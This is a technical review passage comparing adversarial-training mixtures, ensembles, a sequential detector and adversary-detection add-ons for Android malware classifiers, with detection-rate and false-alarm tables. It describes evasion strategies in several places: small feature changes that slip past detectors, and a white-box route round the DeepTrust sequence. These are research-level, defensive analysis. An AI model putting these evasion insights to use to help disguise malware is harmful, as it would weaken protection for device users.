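The main test of a mixture on malware is Li and Li's 2020 experiment. Their detector AT-MA, called AT-MaxMA in later papers, is a single network trained against the max of PGD-ℓ1, PGD-ℓ2, PGD-ℓ∞ and PGD-Adam. They compared it with an undefended network and with two networks trained on one attack each: AT-rFGSM, which used PGD-ℓ∞ with randomised rounding, and AT-Adam, which used PGD-Adam from random starting points. They also trained two ensembles against the same mixture. They trained all the networks for 150 passes through the data and kept the version of each method that did best on validation data, which for the hardened networks included both ordinary and attacked programs.

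For the tests, they drew 800 malicious apps at random from the test set of each dataset, Drebin and Androzoo, and ran 26 attacks:

- 10 that follow gradients, including the four from training
- 4 that use no gradients, such as random noise and mimicry of benign apps
- 5 obfuscation methods, such as renaming variables and encrypting text
- 3 mixtures: the max, the iterative max, and an iterative max with one more gradient attack
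- 4 transfer attacks, which alter malware against other networks and then try it on the target

Many of these attacks were much stronger than the ones used in training. PGD-ℓ2, PGD-ℓ∞ and PGD-Adam could take up to 1,000 steps, compared with 100 in training.

On Drebin, AT-MA caught at least 90% of malware under 19 of the 26 attacks, compared with 14 for AT-rFGSM and 11 for AT-Adam. These counts overstate how much the three defenses help, because the undefended network also caught over 90% under all five obfuscation methods. On the other 21 attacks, the counts are 14, 9 and 6. All three defenses did worse on Androzoo, where AT-MA reached 90% under 11 of the 26 attacks, AT-rFGSM under 7 and AT-Adam under 6.

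The next table gives detection rates, in percent, for the four training attacks and two of their mixtures.

| Attack | Drebin: AT-rFGSM | Drebin: AT-Adam | Drebin: AT-MA | Androzoo: AT-rFGSM | Androzoo: AT-Adam | Androzoo: AT-MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ1 | 41.50 | 49.00 | 90.13 | 37.88 | 26.00 | 89.88 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 96.00 | 89.38 | 96.00 | 74.00 | 82.25 | 76.50 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 48.75 | 74.13 | 72.38 | 97.75 | 78.25 | 52.38 |
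| PGD-Adam | 93.50 | 89.25 | 96.63 | 85.13 | 55.13 | 93.50 |
| Max | 30.13 | 45.00 | 71.13 | 37.25 | 26.00 | 42.25 |
| Iterative max | 22.75 | 15.00 | 65.13 | 36.00 | 25.75 | 29.75 |

AT-MA's clearest gain is against PGD-ℓ1. When PGD-ℓ1 changed one feature at a time, both single-attack detectors missed at least half of the malware, while AT-MA caught about 90% on both datasets. On Drebin, AT-MA also did better against the combined attacks. Under the iterative max, it still missed more than a third of the malware, but its 65.13% detection rate was well above AT-rFGSM's 22.75% and AT-Adam's 15.00%.

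On Drebin, PGD-ℓ∞ accounts for nearly all of AT-MA's failures under a single round of the max attack. PGD-ℓ∞ alone lowers detection to 72.38%, and adding the other three attacks lowers it to 71.13%, a difference of 10 apps out of 800. Li and Li suggest that the ℓ∞ attack was too weak during training, which fits its use of 100 steps in training and 1,000 in testing.

### When the mixture loses to a single attack

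On Androzoo, AT-MA did worse than AT-rFGSM under the iterative max, catching 29.75% of malware (238 apps) compared with 36.00% (288 apps). Under PGD-ℓ∞, AT-MA caught 52.38% and AT-rFGSM caught 97.75%. Li and Li suggest that because AT-MA's loss covers four attacks, it ends up less robust to any one of them than a network trained on that attack alone.

The max rule probably makes this worse. About one in seven Androzoo apps is malicious, so a training batch of 128 contains roughly 19 malicious programs. AT-rFGSM trains on an ℓ∞ example for all 19. If PGD-ℓ1 produces the highest loss for 15 of them, AT-MA trains on at most four ℓ∞ examples in that batch. This would explain why the network resists single-feature changes well but large ones badly. A count of how often each attack won during training would test the idea, but Li and Li do not report one.

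A fixed network also uses the same weights against every attack, so lowering the loss on one altered program can raise it on another. The max rule doesn't correct this until the second program has the highest loss. In principle, training then shifts to that program and the losses even out, but it can stop at a poor compromise, as it did with the max rule on CIFAR-10.

Another reason AT-MA does worse than AT-rFGSM under the iterative max on Androzoo is that it is weak against several attacks, while AT-rFGSM's failures come almost entirely from PGD-ℓ1. AT-rFGSM's detection rate is 37.88% under PGD-ℓ1, 37.25% when the attacker can choose among the four attacks (the max) and 36.00% when the attacker can also repeat the choice (the iterative max), so combining attacks gains the attacker very little. AT-MA's detection rate falls from 52.38% under its worst single attack to 42.25% under the max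 and 29.75% under the iterative max. Training against the max removed the worst weakness of the single-attack detector but left others that an attacker could use together.

The random noise results point to another problem. Li and Li flipped permitted features at random, in increasing numbers, until the program evaded detection or the attempts ran out. AT-MA caught 69.75% of malware under this attack on Androzoo, which is less than it caught under three of the four gradient attacks. An attack that ignores the gradient should not normally beat attacks that follow it, so AT-MA may have the same misleading gradients that Tramèr and Boneh saw on MNIST. There was no such sign on Drebin, where AT-MA caught 95.00% of malware under random noise.

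Training a detector on one attack doesn't guarantee that it will do well against that attack, either. On Drebin, AT-rFGSM caught only 48.75% of malware under PGD-ℓ∞, while AT-MA caught 72.38%. On Androzoo, AT-Adam caught 55.13% under PGD-Adam, while AT-MA caught 93.50%. Much of this is probably because the attacks ran longer in the tests than in training. Training on several attacks seems to have helped in these two cases, perhaps because examples from the other attacks resemble those the longer attacks find.

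A later comparison was more favorable to the mixture. Li and colleagues retrained both kinds of detector for *PAD*, using three attacks in the mixture and leaving out PGD-Adam. Detection rates are again in percent.

| Attack | Drebin: AT-rFGSM | Drebin: AT-MaxMA | Malscan: AT-rFGSM | Malscan: AT-MaxMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 96.55 | 98.09 | 99.16 | 99.52 |
| Max | 44.36 | 80.64 | 5.74 | 61.77 |
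| Iterative max | 43.36 | 69.64 | 1.65 | 47.07 |
| Stepwise | 57.82 | 84.09 | 28.77 | 78.36 |

Here the mixture did no worse than the single-attack detector under PGD-ℓ∞ and far better under every combined attack, so a mixture doesn't have to lose to a single-attack detector. But these experiments differed from the earlier ones in several ways. For example, the feature set excluded the easily renamed component names, and the tests used a much shorter ℓ∞ attack. The experiments also left out Androzoo, the dataset on which the mixture had lost, so the cause of that loss is still unclear.

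Stepwise selection, in the last row, was the weakest of the three mixtures against these detectors, although it did as well as a second round of the max in the three-feature example. AT-MaxMA caught 84.09% of Drebin malware under stepwise selection, compared with 69.64% under the iterative max. Choosing the best immediate step can lead away from a better result several steps later. The comparison isn't quite fair, because stepwise selection had 100 steps, while PGD-ℓ1 inside the other mixtures could take 500. Still, a defender who trains with the stepwise mixture can't assume that it covers everything the iterative max would find.

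### False alarms and training time

AT-MA's robustness came with many more false alarms. Li and Li measured a false-positive rate on Drebin of 0.32% for the undefended network and 3.66% for AT-MA. On Androzoo, the rate rose from 0.48% to 2.13%. AT-MA also missed less of the unaltered malware on Drebin, 1.59% compared with 3.72% for the undefended network. On the Drebin test set, AT-MA caught about 24 more malicious apps and wrongly flagged about 283 more benign ones. The F1 score fell from 96.93% to 87.18%.

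False alarms would matter even more where malware is rarer than in Drebin. If 1% of apps were malicious, a detector with AT-MA's error rates would raise about 98 correct alerts and 362 false ones when screening 10,000 apps, so nearly four in five alerts would be wrong. The undefended network would raise about 96 correct alerts and only 32 false ones, but an attacker could almost always evade it.

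Part of this drawback comes from adversarial training in general. Compared with AT-rFGSM, the mixture added 1.21 points to the false-positive rate on Drebin and more than tripled it on Androzoo. *PAD* retested the method with a weight of 0.01 for attacked malware, where Li and Li had used 1, but the results were similarly uneven, so a low weight evidently doesn't remove the problem. AT-MaxMA wrongly flagged 3.11% of benign apps on Drebin, slightly fewer than AT-rFGSM's 3.43%, but 8.84% on Malscan, compared with AT-rFGSM's 5.49%.

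Training against the mixture also takes more computing. For each batch, AT-MA's four attacks took 350 steps in total, while AT-rFGSM and AT-Adam each took 100. Every step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to obtain the gradient, so AT-MA's searches took about 3.5 times as much computing. This is practical for networks this small, but each attack a defender adds increases the computing needed.

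The results are also harder to interpret because AT-MA had both more varied attacks and more search steps than its rivals. Li and Li trained no single-attack network with 350 steps per batch. *PAD* has a similar imbalance, with 150 steps for AT-MaxMA and 50 for AT-rFGSM. A fair comparison would train a detector against PGD-ℓ∞ with as many steps as the whole mixture, for instance by restarting the attack from several random points.

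The variety of attacks probably explains most of the gain under PGD-ℓ1, because that attack changes a few carefully chosen features, and more steps of PGD-ℓ∞ would mainly produce more examples with large changes. For the other gains, the experiments can't separate the effect of variety from that of extra computing. The extra computing wasn't enough on Androzoo, where AT-MA used 3.5 times as many attack steps as AT-rFGSM and still caught less malware under the iterative max.

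## Training an ensemble against the combined attacks

AT-MA has to withstand four attacks with a single set of weights, and on Androzoo it handled some of them badly. In an ensemble, different members can learn to resist different attacks, and an attacker has to shift their combined output. Li and Li built two ensembles of five networks each for the same 2020 experiment. ADE-MA trains its five networks together against the max mixture, and dADE-MA also gives each network its own training task.

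### How the two ensembles work

Each member produces two raw scores, called logits, one for "benign" and one for "malicious". A network on its own converts its logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. The ensembles combine the members' logits first and then convert the result:

$$\overline{F}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{l} w_i Z_i(x)\right), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{l} w_i = 1$$

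Here $Z_i(x)$ is the pair of logits from member $i$, $w_i$ is that member's weight and $l$ is the number of members.

Averaging logits can give a different answer from averaging probabilities when one member's output is extreme. Suppose three equally weighted members give a malicious program probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 of being malicious. The average probability is 0.60, so the ensemble would flag the program. The averaged logits correspond to a probability of only 0.30, so the program gets through because the one member that was badly wrong outweighs the two that were right. Li and Li chose logits because research on images had found that attacks on averaged logits were more effective than attacks on other combinations, and a stronger attack makes a better inner maximizer.

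ADE-MA's training works as follows:

1. For each malicious program in a batch, run the max mixture against the ensemble's combined output.
2. Update all five members to lower the ensemble's loss on the original batch and on the altered malware.
3. With the members held fixed, adjust the weights $w_i$ to lower the same loss.

The last step uses projected gradient descent, this time to lower the loss:

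$$w^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(w^{(t)} - \alpha_w \nabla_w J\right)$$

$J$ is the ensemble's training loss and $\alpha_w$ is the step size. The projection returns the weights to the nearest values that are non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose a step moves the weights of three members to 0.7, 0.4 and −0.1. The nearest permitted weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0, so the third member drops out.

ADE-MA's loss depends only on the combined output, so a member can be wrong about a program as long as the others make up for it. dADE-MA adds a separate loss for each member:

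$$J_{\text{ens}} = J + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{l} J_i$$

For four of the members, $J_i$ is the loss on malware altered by one attack, with a different attack for each member (PGD-ℓ1, PGD-ℓ2, PGD-ℓ∞ and PGD-Adam). The fifth member's $J_i$ is its loss on the original training data, so that the ensemble keeps a member suited to ordinary programs. Li and Li hoped that different tasks would make the members' mistakes less alike. They set $\gamma$ to 1 on Drebin and 0.1 on Androzoo, so the separate losses counted for much less on Androzoo. All five members also train on the joint loss $J$.

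### A limit on what an ensemble can gain

Li and Li support the design with a theorem about logits. Imagine an ideal network that gives the right logit for every altered program, and let $\eta_i$ be the difference between the ideal logit and the one from member $i$. A member's error is the average of $\eta_i^2$ over a set of altered programs. If the members' errors are non-negatively correlated, meaning that they don't tend to cancel out, then

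$$\text{ensemble error} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{error of the best member}}{l}$$

The proof is short. Because the weights sum to 1, the ensemble's difference from the ideal is $\sum_i w_i \eta_i$. Squaring this gives a term for each member and a cross-term for each pair. Under the assumption, the cross-terms are zero or positive on average, so leaving them out can only lower the total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_i w_i \eta_i\Big)^2\right] \ge \sum_i w_i^2\, \mathbb{E}[\eta_i^2] \ge \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\mathbb{E}[\eta_i^2]} \ge \frac{\min_i \mathbb{E}[\eta_i^2]}{l}$$

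The middle step puts in the best possible weights, which are proportional to $1/\mathbb{E}[\eta_i^2]$. The last step replaces every member's error with the smallest one. (Strictly, the proof needs the average of each product $\eta_i\eta_j$ to be non-negative, while Li and Li write the condition as a product of averages.)

The theorem gives a lower bound on the ensemble's error. If the best of five members has an error of 100, the ensemble's error is at least 20, so if all the members are weak, the ensemble is weak too. The theorem gives no upper bound, and an ensemble can be far worse than its best member.

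Suppose two members have errors of 1 and 100, and their differences from the ideal are independent and average zero. The floor is 0.5. With equal weights, the ensemble's error is (1 + 100)/4 = 25.25, about 25 times that of the better member alone. The best weights, about 0.99 and 0.01, reduce the error to 0.99, which is only 1% lower than the better member's. Two independent members with errors of 1 each would reach the floor of 0.5 with equal weights.

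The weight update should find good weights for the attacks used in training. But if a new attack fools a member that did well in training, that member keeps its large weight.

How much an ensemble gains also depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Li and Li attacked 800 malicious Drebin apps and measured the correlation between the malware logits of each pair of members. Under an iterative max attack, the average correlation was 0.18 for ADE-MA and 0.39 for dADE-MA. Under a mimicry attack, which makes malware resemble chosen benign apps, it was 0.40 for ADE-MA and 0.56 for dADE-MA. By this measure, dADE-MA's members were more alike than ADE-MA's, even though only dADE-MA gives its members different training tasks. This is probably because dADE-MA's separate losses push most members to give altered malware a high score on their own, while ADE-MA's members can offset one another.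 Some pairs in ADE-MA were negatively correlated, so the theorem's assumption didn't fully hold for that ensemble.

Averaging the outputs of five equally accurate members multiplies the mean squared error by $(1+4\rho)/5$ if their errors average zero and each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$. Independent members would cut the error to 20% of a single member's, while correlations of 0.18 and 0.39 would cut it to 34% and 51%. These figures are probably too favourable, because an attack lowers all the members' malware logits together and averaging doesn't remove a shared shift. If every member is off by 3 in the same direction, plus independent noise with a variance of 1, each has a mean squared error of 10 and the average of five has one of 9.2.

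### The ensembles help on one dataset and hurt on the other

The table gives detection rates in percent for the single network and the two ensembles. The attacks on the ensembles were white-box and targeted their combined output. GDKDE is a gradient attack that also moves malware towards regions of feature space where benign apps are common. The mimicry attack here tries 30 benign apps as templates to imitate, and the pointwise attack starts from the mimicry result and undoes unnecessary changes.

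| Attack | Drebin: AT-MA | Drebin: ADE-MA | Drebin: dADE-MA | Androzoo: AT-MA | Androzoo: ADE-MA | Androzoo: dADE-MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | 92.00 | 88.25 | 89.88 | 92.25 | 89.25 | 89.38 |
| BCA | 92.00 | 89.63 | 93.13 | 92.13 | 89.63 | 91.63 |
| PGD-ℓ1 | 90.13 | 85.25 | 89.75 | 89.88 | 88.38 | 88.50 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 96.00 | 94.50 | 96.50 | 76.50 | 95.63 | 96.38 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 72.38 | 81.75 | 84.50 | 52.38 | 92.13 | 88.13 |
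| PGD-Adam | 96.63 | 94.75 | 96.63 | 93.50 | 95.75 | 97.25 |
| GDKDE | 70.13 | 76.13 | 71.13 | 30.63 | 54.50 | 50.88 |
| Random noise | 95.00 | 97.63 | 95.75 | 69.75 | 81.13 | 97.00 |
| Mimicry | 80.38 | 83.00 | 77.75 | 22.88 | 48.88 | 46.25 |
| Pointwise | 79.25 | 81.75 | 76.50 | 19.88 | 46.75 | 40.63 |
| Max | 71.13 | 71.00 | 79.63 | 42.25 | 83.88 | 82.75 |
| Iterative max | 65.13 | 38.25 | 52.75 | 29.75 | 59.63 | 72.75 |
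| Iterative max with GDKDE | 63.13 | 36.13 | 51.00 | 19.13 | 36.50 | 30.13 |

Under the iterative max attack on Drebin, AT-MA caught 521 of the 800 malicious apps, dADE-MA 422 and ADE-MA 306. On Androzoo, dADE-MA caught 582, ADE-MA 477 and AT-MA 238. Compared with AT-MA, the detection rates of dADE-MA and ADE-MA were up to 27 percentage points lower on Drebin and up to 43 points higher on Androzoo.

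On Androzoo, the ensembles improved on AT-MA mostly against attacks where it was weak. Both caught about 90% of malware under PGD-ℓ∞, compared with AT-MA's 52%, and roughly twice as much as AT-MA under mimicry. They did slightly worse than AT-MA against attacks it already resisted, such as Grosse's and BCA. ADE-MA's strength under PGD-ℓ∞ also shows that the ensemble didn't need a member assigned to that attack.

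Testing the ensembles with single attacks but not mixtures would overestimate their robustness. On Drebin, ADE-MA and AT-MA did equally well when the attacker chose among the four attacks once. When the attacker repeated the choice, AT-MA lost 6 points and ADE-MA lost 33. On Androzoo, repetition lowered ADE-MA by 24 points and dADE-MA by 10. One run of a gradient attack probably often stalls on an ensemble before it reaches a vector that would evade detection, and the next attack continues from where it stopped.

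The transfer attacks rarely worked against either ensemble. On Drebin, both ensembles caught at least 92% of malware under each of the four attacks. The most striking Androzoo result came from one of five obfuscation tests on working apps. With four techniques applied together, AT-MA caught 48.28% of the malware, ADE-MA 100% and dADE-MA 96.55%. These percentages deserve little weight because they are consistent with a sample as small as 29 apps.

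### Why the order reversed

Li and Li conclude that an ensemble improves robustness when its members are "robust enough". The theorem partly supports this, since weak members keep its lower bound high. So does a small study of simpler detectors, *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations* (Irawan and Atmajaya, 2026). It combined two linear detectors that both failed badly under PGD, and the ensemble was only marginally better.

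However, the explanation doesn't fit the reversal between the two datasets. The best available guide to the members' robustness is AT-MA, a single network trained on the same mixture. AT-MA was much more robust on Drebin, where the ensembles hurt under the iterative max, and much less robust on Androzoo, where they helped. If members need to be robust first, the opposite should have happened. The members may have differed from AT-MA because they trained jointly. But Li and Li do not report how robust each member was by itself, so one could explain any result afterward by saying the members were or weren't robust enough.

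Li and Li varied the number of attack steps and found that ADE-MA tended to beat AT-MA when gradient attacks took few steps and to lose when they took many. This fits the idea that ensemble members help until the attack becomes too strong. But on Androzoo, ADE-MA beat AT-MA against PGD-ℓ2, PGD-ℓ∞ and PGD-Adam with up to 1,000 steps, so the pattern holds mainly for attacks that change one feature at a time.

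Size is another possible cause. A network with 10,000 inputs and two hidden layers of 160 units has about 1.6 million weights, so each ensemble has about 8.1 million. The extra size may have helped against four attacks on Androzoo, where AT-MA seemed to neglect PGD-ℓ∞. Unlike Grefenstette and colleagues, Li and Li did not compare their ensembles with a single network of the same size, or with networks hardened separately and then combined, so their results can't separate the effects of size, joint training and combination. None of the three explains the losses on Drebin.

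### More false alarms

Both ensembles cost more in everyday accuracy than AT-MA did. All figures are percentages on programs that nobody had altered.

| Detector | Drebin: false-positive rate | Drebin: F1 | Androzoo: false-positive rate | Androzoo: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.32 | 96.93 | 0.48 | 97.26 |
| AT-MA | 3.66 | 87.18 | 2.13 | 93.60 |
| ADE-MA | 4.96 | 83.61 | 4.32 | 88.28 |
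| dADE-MA | 3.69 | 86.94 | 3.65 | 89.77 |

On Drebin, ADE-MA wrongly flagged about 420 of the 8,467 benign test apps, compared with about 310 for AT-MA. On Androzoo, it wrongly flagged about 789 of about 18,260, twice as many as AT-MA. Despite these extra false alarms, ADE-MA caught no more ordinary malware than AT-MA on either dataset, and neither did the other ensemble.

Li and Li suggest that the ensembles concentrate on heavily altered examples that lie far from ordinary programs. The rise in the false-positive rate on both datasets is consistent with this, but they did not test it directly. To see which features dADE-MA relied on, they trained a simpler model to imitate it on Drebin. Of the 20 most important features, 18 helped it recognise benign apps. The fifth most important was a component for showing Google adverts, which is weak evidence of whether an app is malicious. Li and Li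 conclude that hardened detectors rely on less informative features, which are harder to exploit but worse for separating ordinary apps. The iterative max attack with GDKDE still frequently altered 8 of the 20 features.

### DeepTrust: detectors in sequence

*DeepTrust*, published in October 2025, keeps several networks but drops the weighted sum. Its detector, also called DeepTrust, passes each app along a fixed sequence, and a single network gives the final score. The sequence uses two networks with the same architecture but different training.

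The stronger network trains on malware with up to 100 altered features, chosen by the steepest gradients. It also softens each label by averaging it with the probability from a random forest, a detector built from many decision trees. For example, if the forest gives a malicious app a probability of 0.7, the app's target is 0.85 instead of 1. The other network trains on malware with up to 75 altered features, using fewer repetitions and ordinary labels. DeepTrust combines the two networks, but it doesn't combine attacks because both networks train against the same kind.

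An app goes through these steps:

1. If the strong network's score is at least 0.78, that score is final and the app counts as malicious.
2. Otherwise, if the weaker network's score is at least 0.5, that score is final and the app counts as malicious.
3. If the weaker network's score is below 0.5, an auxiliary anomaly detector, trained on benign apps, produces a score. If this is at least 0.5, the weaker network's benign verdict stands.
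4. In all remaining cases, the strong network's original score decides, now with a threshold of 0.5.

*DeepTrust* argues that averaging helps an attacker who can see the score, because the attacker can lower the average gradually without having to fool every network. If two networks give an altered app probabilities of 0.05 and 0.90 of being malicious, the average is 0.475 and the app passes as benign. In the sequence, a score of 0.90 from either network would be enough to catch it.

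The sequence also makes the score a poor guide for an attacker's search. Suppose the strong network gives an app 0.80 and the weaker one gives it 0.95. The output is 0.80. A change that lowers the strong network's score to 0.77 moves the decision to the weaker network, and the output rises to 0.95. An attacker who keeps only changes that lower the output would discard this one, even though it was a step towards evasion. With averaging, the same change would lower the output from 0.875 to 0.86.

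To test the argument, *DeepTrust* paired an undefended network with several others and compared running the networks in sequence with averaging their scores. When the attacker could change 25 features, one hardened network caught 31.4% of malware alone, 40.1% in sequence with the undefended network, and 21.3% when the two networks' scores were averaged.

This comparison favours the sequence. Its false-positive rate was 1.66%, compared with 0.52% for the average, so some of the difference arises because the sequence flags more apps, whether or not they are malware. A lower threshold for the average would have caught more malware but raised more false alarms. The average also gave equal weight to a strong member and a very weak one, as in the example that produced an error of 25.25. ADE-MA learns its weights and trains its members jointly, so the test provides little evidence about ensembles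 of that kind.

The main results come from a 2025 competition. *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, describes its three tests, which cover attacks on feature vectors, attacks on the apps themselves, and the ageing of detectors as malware changes. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The first two tests used 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. The table shows detection rates, in percent, for the feature-vector test by the number of features the attacker could change. SecSVM is a linear detector that spreads its weights evenly over many features.

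| Detector | False-positive rate | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98 | 78.32 | 43.28 | 33.84 | 19.92 |
| Strong network alone | 1.70 | 80.16 | 47.04 | 26.56 | 12.40 |
| Weaker network alone | 0.44 | 75.52 | 17.04 | 9.60 | 4.32 |
| SecSVM | 0.44 | 75.36 | 14.96 | 10.64 | 5.44 |
| Drebin detector | 0.36 | 77.28 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

DeepTrust won this test, catching 249 of the 1,250 malicious apps with 100 changes allowed, though it still missed about four out of five. SecSVM, the runner-up, caught 68. DeepTrust also beat its own strong network under 50 and 100 changes, with fewer false alarms, so the sequence added something beyond that network's training. In the test on working apps, DeepTrust caught 77.68%, almost as many as with no attack. It came second in the test of ageing.

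The developers also tuned the strong network's training against the same type of feature-space attack that the competition used, so a good result against that attack is more likely.

The rules published by ELSA, the European research project behind the competition, assume that the feature-space attacker knows the features and the model, but the attack in the competition did not use the networks' gradients or their separate scores. It was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and randomly varies sets of changes and keeps those that give the lowest final score.

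An attacker who knew the sequence could ignore the jumps in the final score. An app passes as benign if both networks score it below 0.5, whatever the auxiliary detector's output, so the attacker could lower the higher of the two scores directly. The last step returns to the strong network, so it adds no new model to fool. *DeepTrust* reports no attack of this kind, so its detection rates are not comparable with those of ADE-MA and dADE-MA, which faced white-box attacks. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) later used the competition's data in *DroidBreaker* for new attacks on three research detectors, but not on DeepTrust. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran stronger white-box tests on eight other defences, but not on ADE-MA or dADE-MA.

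## Adding a second model that flags manipulated inputs

Every member of an ensemble estimates whether a program is malicious, while an adversary detector scores how manipulated an input looks. An attacker who changes enough features to fool the malware detector may leave traces that the adversary detector can flag.

### The decision rule

Let $f(x)$ be the malware detector's label (1 for malicious, 0 for benign), $\psi(x)$ the adversary detector's score and $\tau$ a threshold. In *PAD*, the two models combine as follows:

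$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } \psi(x) \le \tau \\ 1 & \text{if } \psi(x) > \tau \text{ and } f(x) = 1 \\ \text{not sure} & \text{if } \psi(x) > \tau \text{ and } f(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

If the adversary detector doesn't flag the input, the malware detector's verdict stands. If both models flag it, the system calls it malware. If only the adversary detector flags it, the system abstains and passes the program on for further analysis. The adversary detector therefore changes the outcome only when the malware detector's verdict is benign. To evade the pair, an attacker has to make the malware detector output 0 and keep the adversary detector's score at or below $\tau$.

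The defender scores the unaltered programs in the validation set and sets the threshold $\tau$ to reject a fixed share with the highest scores, usually 5%. With 1,000 validation programs, $\tau$ would fall between the 50th and 51st highest scores. This requires no attacked malware, but about one unaltered program in 20 will exceed the threshold. A lower $\tau$ detects more manipulation but also sends more unaltered programs for analysis.

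Abstaining could also improve accuracy when nobody is attacking, if the rejected programs are the ones the malware detector gets wrong. Li and colleagues checked this by rejecting 1%, 5% and 10% of validation examples. Of the four add-on detectors they tested, only DNN+ clearly improved, with accuracy on the remaining Malscan programs rising from 97.67% with no rejections to 98.58% at the 10% setting. The other three gained at most 0.2 points on either dataset, so most of their abstentions took up an analyst's time without preventing errors.

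### Two ways to count an abstention

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi distinguish two ways of counting abstentions. Deferred counting leaves them out of the results, while conservative counting treats them as malware. The table gives false-positive rates, in percent, on unattacked Malscan programs. The undefended network's rate was 3.13%.

| Adversary detector | Deferred | Conservative | Share of programs deferred |
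|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 3.17 | 5.53 | 3.71 |
| DLA | 2.61 | 4.28 | 5.54 |
| DNN+ | 2.23 | 6.22 | 4.98 |
| ICNN | 3.24 | 10.63 | 5.11 |

The ICNN system would raise about 106 false alarms per 1,000 benign apps under conservative counting. Under deferred counting, it would raise about 32 per 1,000 benign apps that it classified.

The choice of counting method matters even more under attack. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked DNN+, the adversary detector flagged 38.63% of the altered malware, and the malware detector labelled the rest benign. The attack's success rate was therefore 61.37% with conservative counting and 100% with deferred counting.

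*PAD* seems to handle abstentions in whichever way makes the detectors look better. Its results under attack must count abstentions as detections, because some systems score about 97% under attacks that fool the malware detector every time. Its results without an attack either ignore the second model or leave the abstentions out. The detection rates below therefore come with more false alarms, or more manual analysis, than *PAD*'s false-positive rates suggest.

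### What the four detectors measure

All four systems in *PAD* start from an ordinary malware network with two hidden layers of 200 units.

**KDE** (kernel density estimation) measures how close a program's activations, the values inside the network, lie to those of normal programs. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) proposed estimating this density in the last hidden layer, on the idea that manipulated inputs lie away from real data. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) combined the estimate with a threshold, and *PAD* bases its KDE system on that version. With the usual Gaussian kernel, the density is

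$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x) - h(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations, the $x_i$ are $n$ normal programs and $\sigma$ sets the width. A normal program with identical activations contributes 1 to the sum, one at distance $\sigma$ contributes 0.37, and one at distance $3\sigma$ contributes about 0.0001. A low density makes the input suspicious.

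**DLA** (dense-layer analysis) detects attacks with a second neural network that takes as input the activations of every fully connected layer in the classifier. Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) developed it mainly on images. They attacked a trained classifier, recorded its activations on normal and altered inputs, and trained the second network, called the alarm network, to tell the two apart. A human expert examines the inputs it flags.

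**DNN+** adds an output class to the malware network itself, which then classifies each input as benign, malicious or manipulated. The idea comes from *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017). The defender trains a network, attacks it, labels the altered inputs as manipulated, and trains a new network on the original and altered inputs together. Li and colleagues trained both DLA and DNN+ on malware that the max mixture had altered to fool the undefended network.

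**ICNN** (input-convex neural network) works directly on the feature vector and leaves the malware network unchanged. Its output is a convex function of the input, which matters for *PAD*'s theory. Li and colleagues trained it to separate ordinary programs from noisy copies of them, so it needs no attack examples. They made each copy by setting at least half of the features (5,000 of 10,000), chosen at random, to their maximum values.

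### Large changes trigger an alarm and small ones do not

An oblivious attacker targets the malware detector without knowing that an adversary detector exists, while an adaptive attacker tries to evade both. Oblivious attacks should be easier to defend against. Li and colleagues set each threshold to reject 5% of validation examples and ran 11 oblivious attacks. The table gives detection rates, in percent, for three of them. In the mimicry attack, the attacker could try 30 benign apps as templates.

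| Dataset | Attack | KDE | DLA | DNN+ | ICNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | None | 96.28 | 96.80 | 97.02 | 96.62 |
| Drebin | Max mixture | 96.46 | 96.82 | 29.64 | 96.64 |
| Drebin | Stepwise mixture | 32.09 | 27.82 | 31.18 | 32.36 |
| Drebin | Mimicry | 10.64 | 10.64 | 12.82 | 10.00 |
| Malscan | None | 98.02 | 98.41 | 97.86 | 98.11 |
| Malscan | Max mixture | 98.13 | 98.55 | 84.23 | 98.16 |
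| Malscan | Stepwise mixture | 6.00 | 26.68 | 19.03 | 7.32 |
| Malscan | Mimicry | 8.65 | 6.94 | 14.23 | 7.00 |

KDE, DLA and ICNN caught slightly more malware under the max mixture than with no attack. Under the stepwise mixture, they missed more than two thirds of the malware on Drebin and an even larger share on Malscan. Yet the stepwise mixture was the weakest of the three against AT-MaxMA, which has no second model.

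The order reverses because the attacks stop at different points. The max mixture keeps the result with the highest loss, which is usually a very large change. The stepwise mixture stops as soon as the malware detector outputs "benign", which may require changing only a few features. Changing more than necessary doesn't hurt the attacker against a single network, but it makes an adversary detector more likely to flag the program.

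All four detectors miss small changes because of their training data. DLA and DNN+ learned from heavily altered malware, and the ICNN learned from vectors with thousands of random changes. KDE learned only from normal programs, but its density falls noticeably only when activations move far from those of normal programs. An unprotected malware network, by contrast, is very sensitive to small changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi later evaded all four systems with a median of four altered features. A vector with four changes is far closer to the normal examples than to anything these detectors learned to flag.

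The results over time support this explanation. Under rFGSM and PGD-ℓ2, the detection rates of KDE, DLA and ICNN dip early in the attack and then recover as it continues, so an attacker who stopped early would do better than one who ran the full attack. With rFGSM, one step of 0.02 followed by random rounding turns each raised feature into a 1 with a probability of 2%. If the step raises 5,000 absent features, about 100 of them change. After 50 steps in the same direction, all 5,000 change and the detector flags the input.

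DNN+ is the exception under the max mixture. Its malware classes and its "manipulated" class share one network, so an attack on the classification loss can make the network label the input "benign" rather than malware or "manipulated".

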